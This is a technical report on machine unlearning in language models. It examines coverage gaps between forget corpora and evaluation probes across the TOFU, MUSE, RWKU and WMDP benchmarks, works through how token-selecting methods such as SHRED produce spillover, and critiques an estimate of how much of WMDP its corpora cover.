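# Coverage gaps between forget corpora and evaluation probes in machine unlearning

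## What are forget corpora and probes, and how can they come apart?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model to remove a particular part of what it learned. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the field to privacy regulations and the need to remove individual training examples from systems already in use. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, have added further reasons for unlearning, because they can reproduce passages of copyrighted books and contain technical knowledge that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would remove it, but this is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers look for cheaper ways to adjust the finished model.

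The usual way to specify what a model should forget is to give the unlearning method a collection of texts, the forget corpus. A second collection, the retain set, helps keep the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Researchers then use probes, which are questions or completion tasks, to test whether the targeted knowledge is still in the model. The forget corpus and the probes are separate descriptions of the same target, and nothing guarantees that they match.

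### The two-part loss

Most methods continue training the model on a loss, a number that training pushes down. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, write theirs as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model moves away from its old behaviour on the forget corpus. The second is low when the model stays close to its old behaviour on the retain set, and the weight α sets how much this second term counts. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) test a simple version called gradient difference. It uses the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the actual next words, and flips its sign on the forget set but not on the retain set. The same round of training therefore makes the forget set less probable and keeps the retain set about as probable as before. Other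 methods use a different forget term. The one in the WMDP paper is computed from the model's internal activations rather than its output probabilities.

The formula doesn't include the probes. Both of its terms are averages over texts, so a method gets nearly all its information about what to forget from the forget corpus. In one small exception, Li and colleagues also gave their method a list of topic keywords, such as "penetration testing", to set the direction in which it pushes the activations.

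### The retrained reference

The accepted standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget data. If a training procedure $A$ turns a dataset $D$ into a model $A(D)$, and $D_f$ is the part to forget, the reference is $A(D \setminus D_f)$. An unlearned model succeeds to the extent that it behaves like this reference.

Benchmark builders avoid the expense by working at a smaller scale. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a base model that had never trained on the forget or retain texts. They fine-tuned one copy on both sets of texts and another on the retain texts alone. Unlearning starts from the first copy, and the second serves as the reference.

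Their figures show why the target is to match the reference model's score, not to reach zero. On questions about a set of news articles, the starting model scored 63.9 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The reference model, which had never trained on the articles, still scored 33.1, since a model can get part of an answer right without having read the source. Plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget texts with no retain term, brought the score down to 0.0, but it ruined the model, which also scored 0.0 on questions about the retain set.

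Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the reference model statistically. For each question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of these ratios for the two models. A high p-value means that the test detected no difference between them. When the forget set was 1% of the data, none of their four baseline methods reached a p-value of even 0.05, the usual threshold. Some did on larger forget sets, but those models had become unusable.

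### Statements that can be listed, and domains that cannot

How well a forget corpus represents its target depends on whether the target can be written out in full. In *From Domains to Instances*, which introduces the data-generation system BiForget, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) define two kinds of removal. Instance-level removal takes out specific statements or passages that can be listed, such as "Ron is 16 years old." Domain-level removal takes out all knowledge tied to a coherent subject, such as the Harry Potter universe or biosecurity, which cannot be listed in full.

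For each case the BiForget paper separates a "real" forget set from an "ideal" one. The real set contains only texts that occur in the training data. For an instance these are the verbatim copies of the statement. For a domain, the definition assumes a function $\phi$ that labels every text with its subject, and the real set is everything in the training data $D$ that carries the label $q$:

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D : \phi(x) = q\}$$

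The ideal set adds every text outside the training data that carries the same information, whether as a paraphrase or as a logical consequence:

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\}$$

Under these definitions, the ideal set for a single statement is manageable because it contains only the sentence and its variants. When the BiForget system reworded such statements, the variety of meaning often levelled off within one round.

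A domain is different because even the real set is unavailable. Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data. Even with access, finding the relevant texts is hard because a model may have learned one fact from many scattered texts, a problem that *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares to finding a needle in a haystack. Any forget corpus for a domain is therefore a sample, and so is any set of probes. If different people collect the two in different ways, some probes will require facts that the corpus does not contain.

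### How four benchmarks tie probes to corpus

In TOFU, the forget corpus and the probes use the same question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The unlearning method trains on the pairs about those authors, and the evaluators then test the model on the same pairs. The test rewords some answers, but the forget set always states the underlying fact (for example, that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction), so a coverage gap is close to impossible.

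Maini and colleagues call TOFU's task "entity level" forgetting because the model should lose everything about a person, while the BiForget paper classifies it as instance-level removal. The second label fits better, since each author is fictional and the twenty pairs contain everything there is to know about them. Maini and colleagues also acknowledge that unlearning in practice has two hard parts, finding a suitable forget set and running an effective method on it. TOFU provides the forget set, so it tests only the method.

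MUSE uses real prose, with BBC news articles in one half of the benchmark and the Harry Potter books in the other. Lee and colleagues cut the texts into excerpts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each excerpt, they asked GPT-4 to write a question that only that excerpt could answer, with an answer copied from it exactly. They discarded every pair whose answer did not appear verbatim in the excerpt, so here too each probe comes with a passage that covers it. For example, one question is about the share of Israel's arms imports that came from the United States between 2019 and 2023, and the article gives the figure, 69%.

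RWKU supplies no forget corpus and no retain set. Its targets are 200 famous people, and an unlearning method receives the model, the target's name and a short description. The 13,131 forget probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts meant to elicit knowledge the model seems to have lost. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write the probes from each person's Wikipedia page and kept only those that Llama 3 8B could already answer. Coverage is undefined until someone chooses a corpus. Jin and colleagues suggest having the original model write one about the target. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a recent unlearning method, uses 4,000 short biographies of the 200 people. Two teams can therefore run the same benchmark with different coverage, and a fact on Stephen King's Wikipedia page may appear in both teams' corpora, only one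 or neither.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the only one of the four benchmarks that targets whole domains and also supplies a corpus. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions from their own models of how an attack might unfold. The biology forget corpus consists of research papers that also served as material for the questions. For cybersecurity, the team collected documents by topic from the code-sharing site GitHub, so the texts are less closely tied to the questions. This looseness is partly deliberate. Li and colleagues do not let methods train on the questions because they want methods capable of "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". The drawback, as Hu and colleagues point out, is that the released corpus does not list every concept the questions test. Researchers still use the corpus and questions together without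 changing them. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and measures forgetting by accuracy on its questions.

| Benchmark | What the method receives | Where the probes come from | Room for a coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, by Maini and colleagues | Question-answer pairs about invented authors | The same pairs | Practically none |
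| MUSE, by Lee and colleagues | News articles or the Harry Potter books | GPT-4, working from excerpts of those texts | Practically none |
| RWKU, by Jin and colleagues | A person's name and the model | GPT-4, working from Wikipedia pages | Depends on the corpus each team brings |
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | Papers and web documents on the topic | Experts, working from threat models | Wide in cybersecurity, narrower in biology |

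### Coverage, with a worked case

A probe is covered if the forget corpus states or clearly implies the knowledge it needs, and uncovered otherwise. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of covered probes}}{\text{number of all probes}}$$

The coverage gap is one minus the coverage. Both numbers are properties of a corpus paired with a set of probes, and both can be computed before training a model.

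Suppose the domain to remove is beekeeping and the forget corpus is three pages long. Page 1 describes a hive, including the grille that keeps the queen out of the honey boxes and the gap of six to nine millimetres that bees leave free of comb. Page 2 is about the varroa mite, a parasite that breeds in sealed brood cells and prefers those of drones, the male bees. Page 3 covers the harvest, including the fact that honey with more than about 20% water ferments. The probes are ten multiple-choice questions.

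| Probe | Covered? |
|---|---|
| 1. How wide a gap do bees leave free of comb? | Yes, page 1 |
| 2. Where does the varroa mite breed? | Yes, page 2 |
| 3. Above what water content does honey ferment? | Yes, page 3 |
| 4. Which pest does a beekeeper reduce by cutting out drone brood? | Yes, page 2 implies it |
| 5. How many days does a queen take to develop? | No |
| 6. What does the waggle dance convey? | No |
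| 7. Which disease turns larvae into a ropy brown mass? | No |
| 8. Why does a colony swarm? | No |
| 9. What do workers feed a larva to raise a queen? | No |
| 10. Which shrub's nectar can make honey poisonous? | No |

Coverage is 4/10, or 40%, so the gap is 60%. Questions 4 and 5 require judgement. The answer to question 4 isn't on any page, but anyone who has read page 2 can work it out. Question 5 is uncovered even though it shares the word "queen" with page 1, because that page does not cover how queens develop.

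Now take a model that answers all ten correctly, and a method that removes exactly what the three pages state or imply and touches nothing else. With four options per question, the model will on average get one of the four covered questions right by chance. It keeps the other six, so it scores 7 out of 10. In general, if $C$ is the coverage and $a$ is the model's accuracy on uncovered probes, exact removal leaves an expected score of

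$$(1 - C)\,a + 0.25\,C$$

A reader who expected the score to fall to 25% would call 70% a failure, even though the method did exactly what its corpus specified. A method that reached 25% would have changed the model's answers about six things that aren't in the pages. This is called spillover, and whether it is welcome depends on what the person who ordered the removal wanted.

In a domain such as beekeeping, the retrained reference could be either of two models, so it does not settle the matter. One is trained without the three pages. It would still see thousands of other pages about bees, and might well answer all ten questions, including the four that the three pages cover. The other is trained without any text on beekeeping and would do badly on most of the questions. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the same group as the BiForget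 paper, warns that a convenient forget dataset can leave out records that contributed to the target knowledge. Whenever it does, the two references differ. TOFU avoids the problem because no other text mentions its fictitious authors.

There is also a reverse gap, which consists of facts in the corpus that no probe tests. Suppose the three pages contain twenty separate facts and the ten questions draw on only four of them. A method could leave the other sixteen in the model without changing the score. The two gaps vary independently because coverage is a share of the probes, while the reverse gap is a number of facts. Adding a fourth page on queens would cover questions 5 and 9 and raise coverage to 60%, but if that page held ten facts, the number of untested facts would rise from sixteen to twenty-four. TOFU has no reverse gap because every pair in the forget set is also a probe. MUSE has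 one despite almost complete coverage, because its questions sample passages from long books and leave the rest of the text untested.

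## Why can a method that selects tokens not remove what the corpus never mentions?

Most words in a forget corpus don't carry the knowledge that a model is meant to lose. In the sentence "Bees leave a gap of six to nine millimetres free of comb," the measurement is the knowledge, while "of" and "to" are ordinary English that the model needs elsewhere. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) therefore argues that unlearning should target only the tokens that carry information specific to the forget texts. Token-selecting methods apply all or most of the forgetting loss to chosen tokens. They tend to damage the model less as a result, but they can only select tokens that are in the corpus.

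The consequences are clear in SHRED because it has no retain set and uses the forget corpus both to remove knowledge and to protect everything else.

### How SHRED works

SHRED starts from the information-theoretic idea that a token to which the model gives probability $p$ carries $-\log p$ units of information, so the least predictable tokens carry the most. Hu and colleagues observed that names, dates and technical terms tend to have low probabilities, while punctuation and stock phrases have high ones. Memorising a text raises all these probabilities, but they report that the order stays the same, so "six" is still harder to predict than "of".

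In the first of its four stages, SHRED runs the original model, which serves as the teacher, over the corpus. At each position $t$, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, written $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. SHRED skips the opening of each text, where tokens are hard to predict only because there is so little context. In a question-answer pair, it skips the whole question.

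In the second stage, SHRED sorts the remaining positions by the probability the teacher gave to the token in the text. The lowest $P$ percent (50 by default) become forget positions.

The third stage builds a target distribution for every position. At a forget position, SHRED sets the probability of the memorised token to zero and scales up the others until they add to one. At every other position, the target is the teacher's unchanged distribution.

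Suppose the text so far is "Bees leave a gap of" and the teacher assigns probability to four continuations. Removing "six", which has probability 0.40, leaves 0.60, so SHRED divides each remaining probability by 0.60.

| Next token | Teacher | Target after removing the memorised token | Target after removing the nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| six (in the corpus) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| five | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
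| eight | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| ten | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The last column shows SHRED's wider variant, for cases where paraphrases of the memorised text must also be removed. It removes the memorised token and the nucleus, the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Here the nucleus is "six", "five" and "eight". With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the remaining 0.1 of the probability would be spread over many unlikely tokens.

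The fourth stage is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output distributions of another. A copy of the model, the student, learns to match the targets by reducing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') = \sum_{x \in D_f} \; \sum_{t \in T} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z'_t|_{K_t})\big)$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget corpus, $T$ is the set of positions that SHRED did not skip, $q_t$ is the target distribution, and $z'_t$ is the student's raw scores for the next token. To save memory, SHRED compares the target and student distributions only on a short list $K_t$ of likely tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ.

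At the start of training, the student is identical to the teacher. In the example, the position contributes $\log(1/0.60) \approx 0.51$ to the loss when SHRED removes only "six", and $\log(1/0.10) \approx 2.30$ when it removes the nucleus. The positions outside the forget set contribute nothing at first, because the student's predictions match the target there. Once training changes the student, these positions add to the loss and pull the student back towards the teacher. They serve as anchors, as a retain set does in other methods.

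Any reimplementation has to keep the demoted token on the short list. Hu and colleagues describe drawing up this list after the demotion. If that dropped the demoted token, the student and target would match everywhere from the start, so the loss would be zero and the method would do nothing.

$P$ controls the trade-off between forgetting and general ability. On TOFU, setting it to 10% kept most of the model's ability but removed little, and the best results came at 50% to 75%. At 100%, no anchors are left, and SHRED becomes nearly the same as the earlier method UNDIAL, with a worse trade-off.

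### An absent concept has no term in the loss

The double sum in the loss runs over the texts in the corpus and the positions in each text. In the beekeeping case, page 2 contributes terms for words such as "varroa" and "drone", and training makes the model less likely to produce them. No page mentions the waggle dance, so no term in the sum depends on how the model completes a sentence about it.

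Raising $P$ does not help, because even at 100% SHRED would demote only the eligible tokens on the same three pages. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if a concept in a question never appears in the corpus, the selection "cannot demote it".

The nucleus variant can remove words that the corpus does not contain, but only as continuations of corpus sentences. For example, page 3 might include the words "the beekeeper harvests honey", and "royal", as in "royal jelly", might be among the teacher's likelier alternatives to "honey". Royal jelly is also the answer to uncovered question 9, about what workers feed a larva to raise a queen. The variant would make "royal" less likely after "the beekeeper harvests", but it would add no term for the position after "workers feed a future queen", where the model has to produce the answer.

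### How the answer to an uncovered question can still change

Spillover is possible because all of a model's answers come from the same parameters. A short derivation gives its approximate size.

Let $u$ be a question, $a$ its correct answer, and $\log p_\theta(a \mid u)$ the log-probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. One step of training with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss:

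$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

For a small move, the change in any smooth function is close to the inner product of its gradient with the move. Applying this to the log-probability of the answer gives

$$\Delta \log p(a \mid u) \;\approx\; -\,\eta \, \big\langle \nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid u), \; \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) \big\rangle$$

with an error of the order of $\eta^2$. The answer becomes less likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, stays as it was if they are at right angles, and becomes more likely if they point in opposite directions.

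In a toy model with two parameters, let the step size be 0.1 and the gradient of the loss be $(2, 1)$. A question about the comb gap, which the corpus covers, might have the same gradient. The inner product is then 5, so the log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.5 and its probability drops to 61% of what it was. For a question about swarming with the gradient $(1, 0)$, the inner product is 2 and the right answer keeps 82% of its probability. For a question about the waggle dance with the gradient $(-1, 2)$, the inner product is zero and the probability does not change.

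Several groups have used this product under different names. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) derives it for gradient ascent, where the sign flips because the step goes up the slope of the loss. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) calls it the G-effect and tracks it through training. The product describes a single step, so the effect of a whole run is the sum over all steps, with both gradients recomputed at each one. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before using it, so the rescaled step replaces that gradient in the product.

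Most covered questions also change through this formula. The corpus has a sentence about varroa, but the question is worded differently, so the question itself is not a term in the loss. The inner product is large because the sentence and the question draw on the same association. Training acts on the probe directly only in a benchmark like TOFU, where corpus and probes coincide. Covered and uncovered probes therefore differ in degree when measured by the inner product.

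On a multiple-choice question, the model picks the option with the highest score, so unlearning changes its choice only if the right option's score falls below that of a wrong one. An update that lowers all four scores equally leaves the choice unchanged.

### When the product is large

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result for a step on the example $(x, y)$ and its effect in another context $x'$:

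$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The factor $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores. For SHRED, it is the student's probabilities minus the target's. In the comb example, this is $(0.40, -0.20, -0.13, -0.07)$ when SHRED removes only "six", and $(0.40, 0.30, 0.20, -0.90)$ when it removes the nucleus. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the outputs in the two contexts depend on the model's parameters. The factor $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability.

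Spillover is therefore large when the push is strong and the two contexts share many parameters. The nucleus variant more than doubles the push at this position, so it may cause more spillover than the narrow one, but it gives no more control over where the effect lands. The loss also matters, because SHRED's push fades as the student approaches its target, while gradient ascent has no target and its push does not fade. When Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU, the harm to the data meant to be kept rose and fell with the effect on the forget data and was similar in size.

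Averaging gradients over many texts adds to the problem. Hu and colleagues found that SHRED preserved general ability better when each update used only one or two forget texts. They suggest that in large batches the text-specific parts of the gradient cancel out, leaving the shared part, which affects unrelated material.

It is harder to determine which contexts share parameters. Kim and colleagues tested whether facts about the same person do. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 fictitious TOFU authors, then applied gradient ascent to five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answer had fallen from almost 1 to 0.31 for the targeted facts, 0.62 for the omitted facts about the same authors, and 0.66 for facts about other authors. The drop for the omitted facts was only slightly larger than the drop for facts about other authors, so most of it was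 general damage to the model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *PrivUn*. They trained a model on emails from the energy company Enron and asked it for people's private details, always with a question of the same form. Before unlearning, it gave the right detail 14.5% of the time. Gradient ascent on a fifth of the details reduced this to 0.49% for that fifth and 0.43% for the rest, which were not used in unlearning. The model still answered questions about news articles almost as well as before, so its general performance had not collapsed.

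The two results are consistent if the form of a question matters more than its subject. In Kim and colleagues' study, the omitted facts were about the same person as the requested ones but were of different kinds. The Enron details belonged to different people but all answered one question template, so suppressing some of them taught the model to withhold that type of answer. Chen and colleagues also measured the inner product directly. Among details outside the forget set, it correlated with the amount of forgetting at 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO, a gentler related method. Forgetting did not correlate with how closely people were connected in the email network.

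Sharing a topic with the forget corpus has a small effect on questions the corpus doesn't cover. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) applied gradient ascent to sets of 50 Wikipedia passages and then tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget passages, 3.6 points on other passages from the same topic, and 2.9 points on unrelated topics.

The size of the effect also varies between source texts. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearning one set of claims sometimes damaged a second set that the training had left out. This happened for some scientific papers and not for others. The pattern was similar across six combinations of algorithm and forget set, which suggests that the difference comes from the papers rather than the algorithms.

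These results suggest that when a careful method unlearns the GitHub forget documents, the effect will spread only weakly to WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The documents and questions share a subject but differ in form, and form seems to matter more to how far unlearning spreads.

### What the anchors do to spillover

SHRED's anchors should weaken it further. In the first step they have no effect, since the student still matches the teacher there, and any saving comes from pushing on fewer tokens. After that, each update that changes the model's predictions at an anchored position meets resistance. If $\delta$ is the total change in the parameters so far, the penalty from the anchors is roughly

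$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^{\top} F \, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the anchored predictions are to each direction of change. Training can still move freely in directions that affect the forget tokens alone. Directions that also affect ordinary phrasing become expensive.

Anchored words protect an uncovered question to the extent that it relies on the same parameters they do. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) states that a step that improves the model on a retained example also improves it on any other example whose gradient has a positive inner product with the retained example's gradient. The waggle dance question consists largely of common English words and general talk about bees, and the three pages are full of anchored tokens of the same kind, so the anchors would tend to preserve the model's answer. They don't protect directions in parameter space that matter for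 the waggle dance but for nothing on the pages.

This kind of restraint can be strong. Chen and colleagues repeated gradient ascent with an added penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on news articles. The model still gave the right private detail 12.2% of the time for details in the forget set and 13.1% for the others, compared with 14.5% at the start. The penalty had prevented the spillover, but also nearly all of the intended forgetting. To avoid that outcome, SHRED leaves the most informative half of the tokens without anchors. If this works, the model loses the targeted facts but keeps those the corpus doesn't cover, which is good for general ability but bad for anyone hoping to remove a domain using a partial corpus. SHRED lowered scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 points, which is consistent with this.

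### Other ways of choosing tokens

SHRED's rule is rough, because a token can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the targeted knowledge. Other methods select tokens more carefully.

Selective Unlearning, the method of Wan and colleagues, compares two assistant models. One has trained on all the data and the other on the retain set alone. A token $t_i$ is selected if their predictions for it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

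$$|p^1(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - p^2(t_i \mid t_{<i})| > \gamma$$

A large difference suggests that the model could have learned the token only from the forget texts. The method then applies its forgetting loss to a window of five tokens around each selected one, to cover the whole phrase. The assistants can be counts of short word sequences, which take about 20 megabytes and gave better overall results than large neural assistants.

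Entropy-guided Token Weighting, or ETW, needs no assistants. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the entropy $H_i$ of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. In an answer of $n$ tokens, the weight of token $i$ is

$$\omega_i = \frac{n \, H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

Unlike SHRED's rule, this weighting accounts for the alternatives. In the comb example, "six" has a probability of 0.40 and the rest is spread over three other numbers, which gives an entropy of 1.28. If one alternative had the remaining 0.60, the entropy would be 0.67 and "six" would get about half the weight before rescaling, whereas SHRED would rank the two cases equally.

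Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, let the retain set settle the matter. They treat a token as safe to forget if the model can lose it without getting worse on the retain set. For a set $A$ of tokens from the forget corpus, they define the retain conflict as

$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta} \Big[ R(\theta) - R^{*} + \sum_{i \in A} \big( \ell_f^{\,i}(\theta) - \ell_f^{\min} \big) \Big]$$

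$R(\theta)$ is the loss on the retain set and $R^{*}$ is its lowest possible value. The sum measures how far the tokens in $A$ are from being fully forgotten. Conflict should be low for a name or a date, because some model can forget it and still do well on the retain set, and high for a word like "of".

Computing this for every token would require a separate optimisation for each, so Yüce and colleagues train a simple scorer that uses the model's internal activations to give each token a weight between 0 and 1. They alternate between updating the scorer and updating the model. They also prove that the ideal solution of the underlying problem selects only tokens that are safe to forget, provided the two kinds of token are cleanly separated and the number to select is no larger than the number that are safe to forget.

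These refinements improve the choice of tokens. Yüce and colleagues compared the scores with labels marking which words in TOFU's answers carry the facts. They measured how often a method ranks a random fact-bearing token above a random filler token, where guessing gives 50%. Their learned scorer reached 75%. Entropy reached about 67%, and so did low probability, which orders tokens the way SHRED does. Comparing two neural assistants, as Selective Unlearning does, did worse than both.

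None of these rules lets the method remove what the corpus never mentions. In every case the forgetting loss is a weighted sum over tokens of the forget corpus, and the rules differ only in the weights. The theorem of Yüce and colleagues describes perfect selection, but even a perfect selector can only choose among the tokens in the corpus. On the three beekeeping pages, it would correctly select the tokens about the mite, the comb gap and the water content of honey. It could not assign a weight to the waggle dance, because the pages contain no tokens about it.

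A retain set can even work against removing knowledge that the forget corpus doesn't cover. If the retain set contains an article on bee communication, perhaps because nobody thought to exclude it, training will preserve what the model knows about the waggle dance.

### Not aimed at, rather than impossible

A token-selecting method "cannot" remove knowledge that the forget corpus never mentions in the sense that it does not target that knowledge. The knowledge may still be lost.

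Wu and Zhou (2026) report a counterexample in *Unlearning What Matters*. Their method, TokenUnlearn, masks the nouns in a forget text and measures how much each token's probability changes. It combines this measure with entropy and selects the top 20% of tokens, a far smaller share than SHRED's default. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions still fell from 46.3% to about the 25% expected from guessing.

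Two features of TokenUnlearn make strong spillover plausible. It has no anchors on the unselected tokens of the corpus, only a lightly weighted penalty on separate retain texts. It also applies its token selection to existing forget losses, including gradient ascent, which does not level off. The loss can matter as much as the selection. When Yüce and colleagues gave a model perfect token labels on TOFU, their score for forgetting minus damage was 39.5 with plain gradient ascent and 86.2 with a loss that levels off.

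So the argument from the missing term supports the prediction that careful methods with good anchors should have little effect on uncovered questions. A proof of impossibility would require the inner product to be zero for every uncovered question at every step of training, and there is no reason to expect that in a network that uses the same parameters for all its answers.

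## How much of WMDP do its forget corpora cover?

How much a careful method should change WMDP scores depends on how many of the questions the forget corpora cover. Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpora cover 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. A low figure is plausible given how the benchmark was built, but their estimate is based on a close look at only five questions.

### Building the questions and the corpora

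WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them using threat models of how an attack might unfold. To avoid publishing dangerous details, Li and colleagues aimed for knowledge that comes before a hazardous step, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

The cybersecurity threat model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, launching the attack, and keeping control of the compromised machine. Li and colleagues emphasize the second stage because it is often the hardest. Many questions therefore test whether a model can read source code, machine instructions or captured network traffic. Questions about the later stages are often about particular hacking tools.

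The papers in the biology forget corpus come from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The experts used some of these papers to write the questions, so coverage should be high but may not be complete. Some biology questions cover the history of bioterrorism and ways around export controls, and some of these questions may draw on sources outside PubMed.

For the cybersecurity corpus, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty phrases, such as "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing". They then had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and kept only those rated 9 or higher.

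Both steps probably lowered coverage. Three of the search phrases are variants of "fuzzing", which means feeding a program malformed input to find faults, and several others concern attacks on hardware. None of the phrases includes the tools that the threat model lists for the last stage, so documents about those tools were included only if they matched a broader phrase such as "red team". Mixtral was instructed to favour step-by-step procedures and to mark down textbooks and other material without enough detail to carry out an attack. But answering a question about how an operating system stores passwords requires the kind of background that a textbook provides.

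### Counting shared keywords

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap with a simple word search. They took every word of at least seven characters from the correct answer to each question, leaving out common function words. A question counted as a match if any of these words appeared in the corpus. They then repeated the search with words from the questions.

| Domain | Questions | Question shares a keyword with the corpus | Correct answer shares a keyword with the corpus |
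|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 99.9% | 46.1% |

Matches on question keywords are almost no evidence of coverage, because terms from the field also appear in general prose. Hu and colleagues rely on the answer keywords, which match for about 1,183 biology questions and 916 cybersecurity questions.

They present the comparison as a test of an assumption behind WMDP, that models learned the tested knowledge from the forget corpus. If so, leaving the corpus out of the training data should lower scores towards chance. Li and colleagues don't make that assumption, and describe the corpus as a sample that "approximates WMDP". Scores might not fall even if the corpus covered all of WMDP, since a model can learn the same facts from other pages. The overlap is still worth measuring because it indicates how much of the tested knowledge is in the texts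 given to an unlearning method.

A match is weak evidence of coverage. The cybersecurity corpus that Hu and colleagues used has 1,000 documents of about 8,000 tokens each, or about eight million tokens in total, and almost any ordinary long word will occur somewhere in that much technical writing. A missing match is also hard to interpret, because the corpus may lack the subject, or the correct answer may just be a number, an acronym or a piece of code, with no long word to match.

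### The five inspected matches

Hu and colleagues recognised that many matches could be coincidences, so they closely examined five from cybersecurity. They called a match "direct" if the document answers the question, "analogical" if it describes a related pattern, and "spurious" if it shares only the matched word with the question.

| Subject of the question | Matching word | Where the word occurs in the corpus | Verdict |
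|---|---|---|---|
| Why Windows stored only one kind of password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for an account | special | "Specially", in notes on attacking a phone's graphics memory | Spurious |
| What a short macro does | downloads | Web addresses in a guide to analysing router firmware | Spurious |
| Where to place a guard value that protects part of memory | address | Hardware addresses of network devices | Spurious |
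| The first step in setting up one feature of an attack-simulation tool | the name of a command | Instructions for a similar feature of the same tool | Analogical |
| What a short program prints | checksum | A warning message from a debugger | Spurious |

Hu and colleagues count the analogical match as genuine and reach a rate of one in five. Judges could disagree about whether that match meets this report's definition of a covered probe. The document never mentions the feature in the question, but it shows how to start a similar one, so a reader could reasonably guess the right option. A strict judge would count none of the five as covered.

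The examples also show faults in the search. "Special" seems to have matched "specially", so the search apparently accepted parts of words. In the question about the program, all four options contain "checksum", so finding it in the corpus doesn't help distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. "Address" also appears in both the right option and a wrong one.

Other faults could make coverage look too low. Hu and colleagues show one document per match, and the four spurious matches came from documents 0, 3, 15 and 54 in the corpus. Such low numbers suggest that the search stopped at the first document containing the keyword. If so, the inspection showed only that this document doesn't answer the question. The correct answer about Windows also includes the words "character" and "password", and a later document on passwords might have covered it. The one genuine match came from document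 872, and its keyword was a rare technical term that probably seldom appears by coincidence.

### From one in five to 10–15%

Applying the rate of one in five to all the matches gives a coverage of

$$0.461 \times 0.20 = 0.092$$

or about 9%. Hu and colleagues write "roughly 10–15%" without explaining the difference. To reach their range from the matches alone, between 22% and 33% of the matches would have to be genuine.

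A sample of five is too small to estimate the rate precisely. An exact 95% confidence interval for one success in five runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Multiplying by 46.1% gives a coverage of 0.2% to 33%, or 5 to about 650 questions. With the stricter count of zero in five, the interval for coverage is zero to 24%.

Even these intervals assume a random sample, but Hu and colleagues used the first five matches. These are numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, so five of the first six questions had a match, compared with 46.1% of the whole set. That would happen by chance only about 8% of the time, so the opening questions may not be typical. A random sample of 100 matches would have been far more useful. If 20 had proved genuine, the interval would have been about 6% to 13%.

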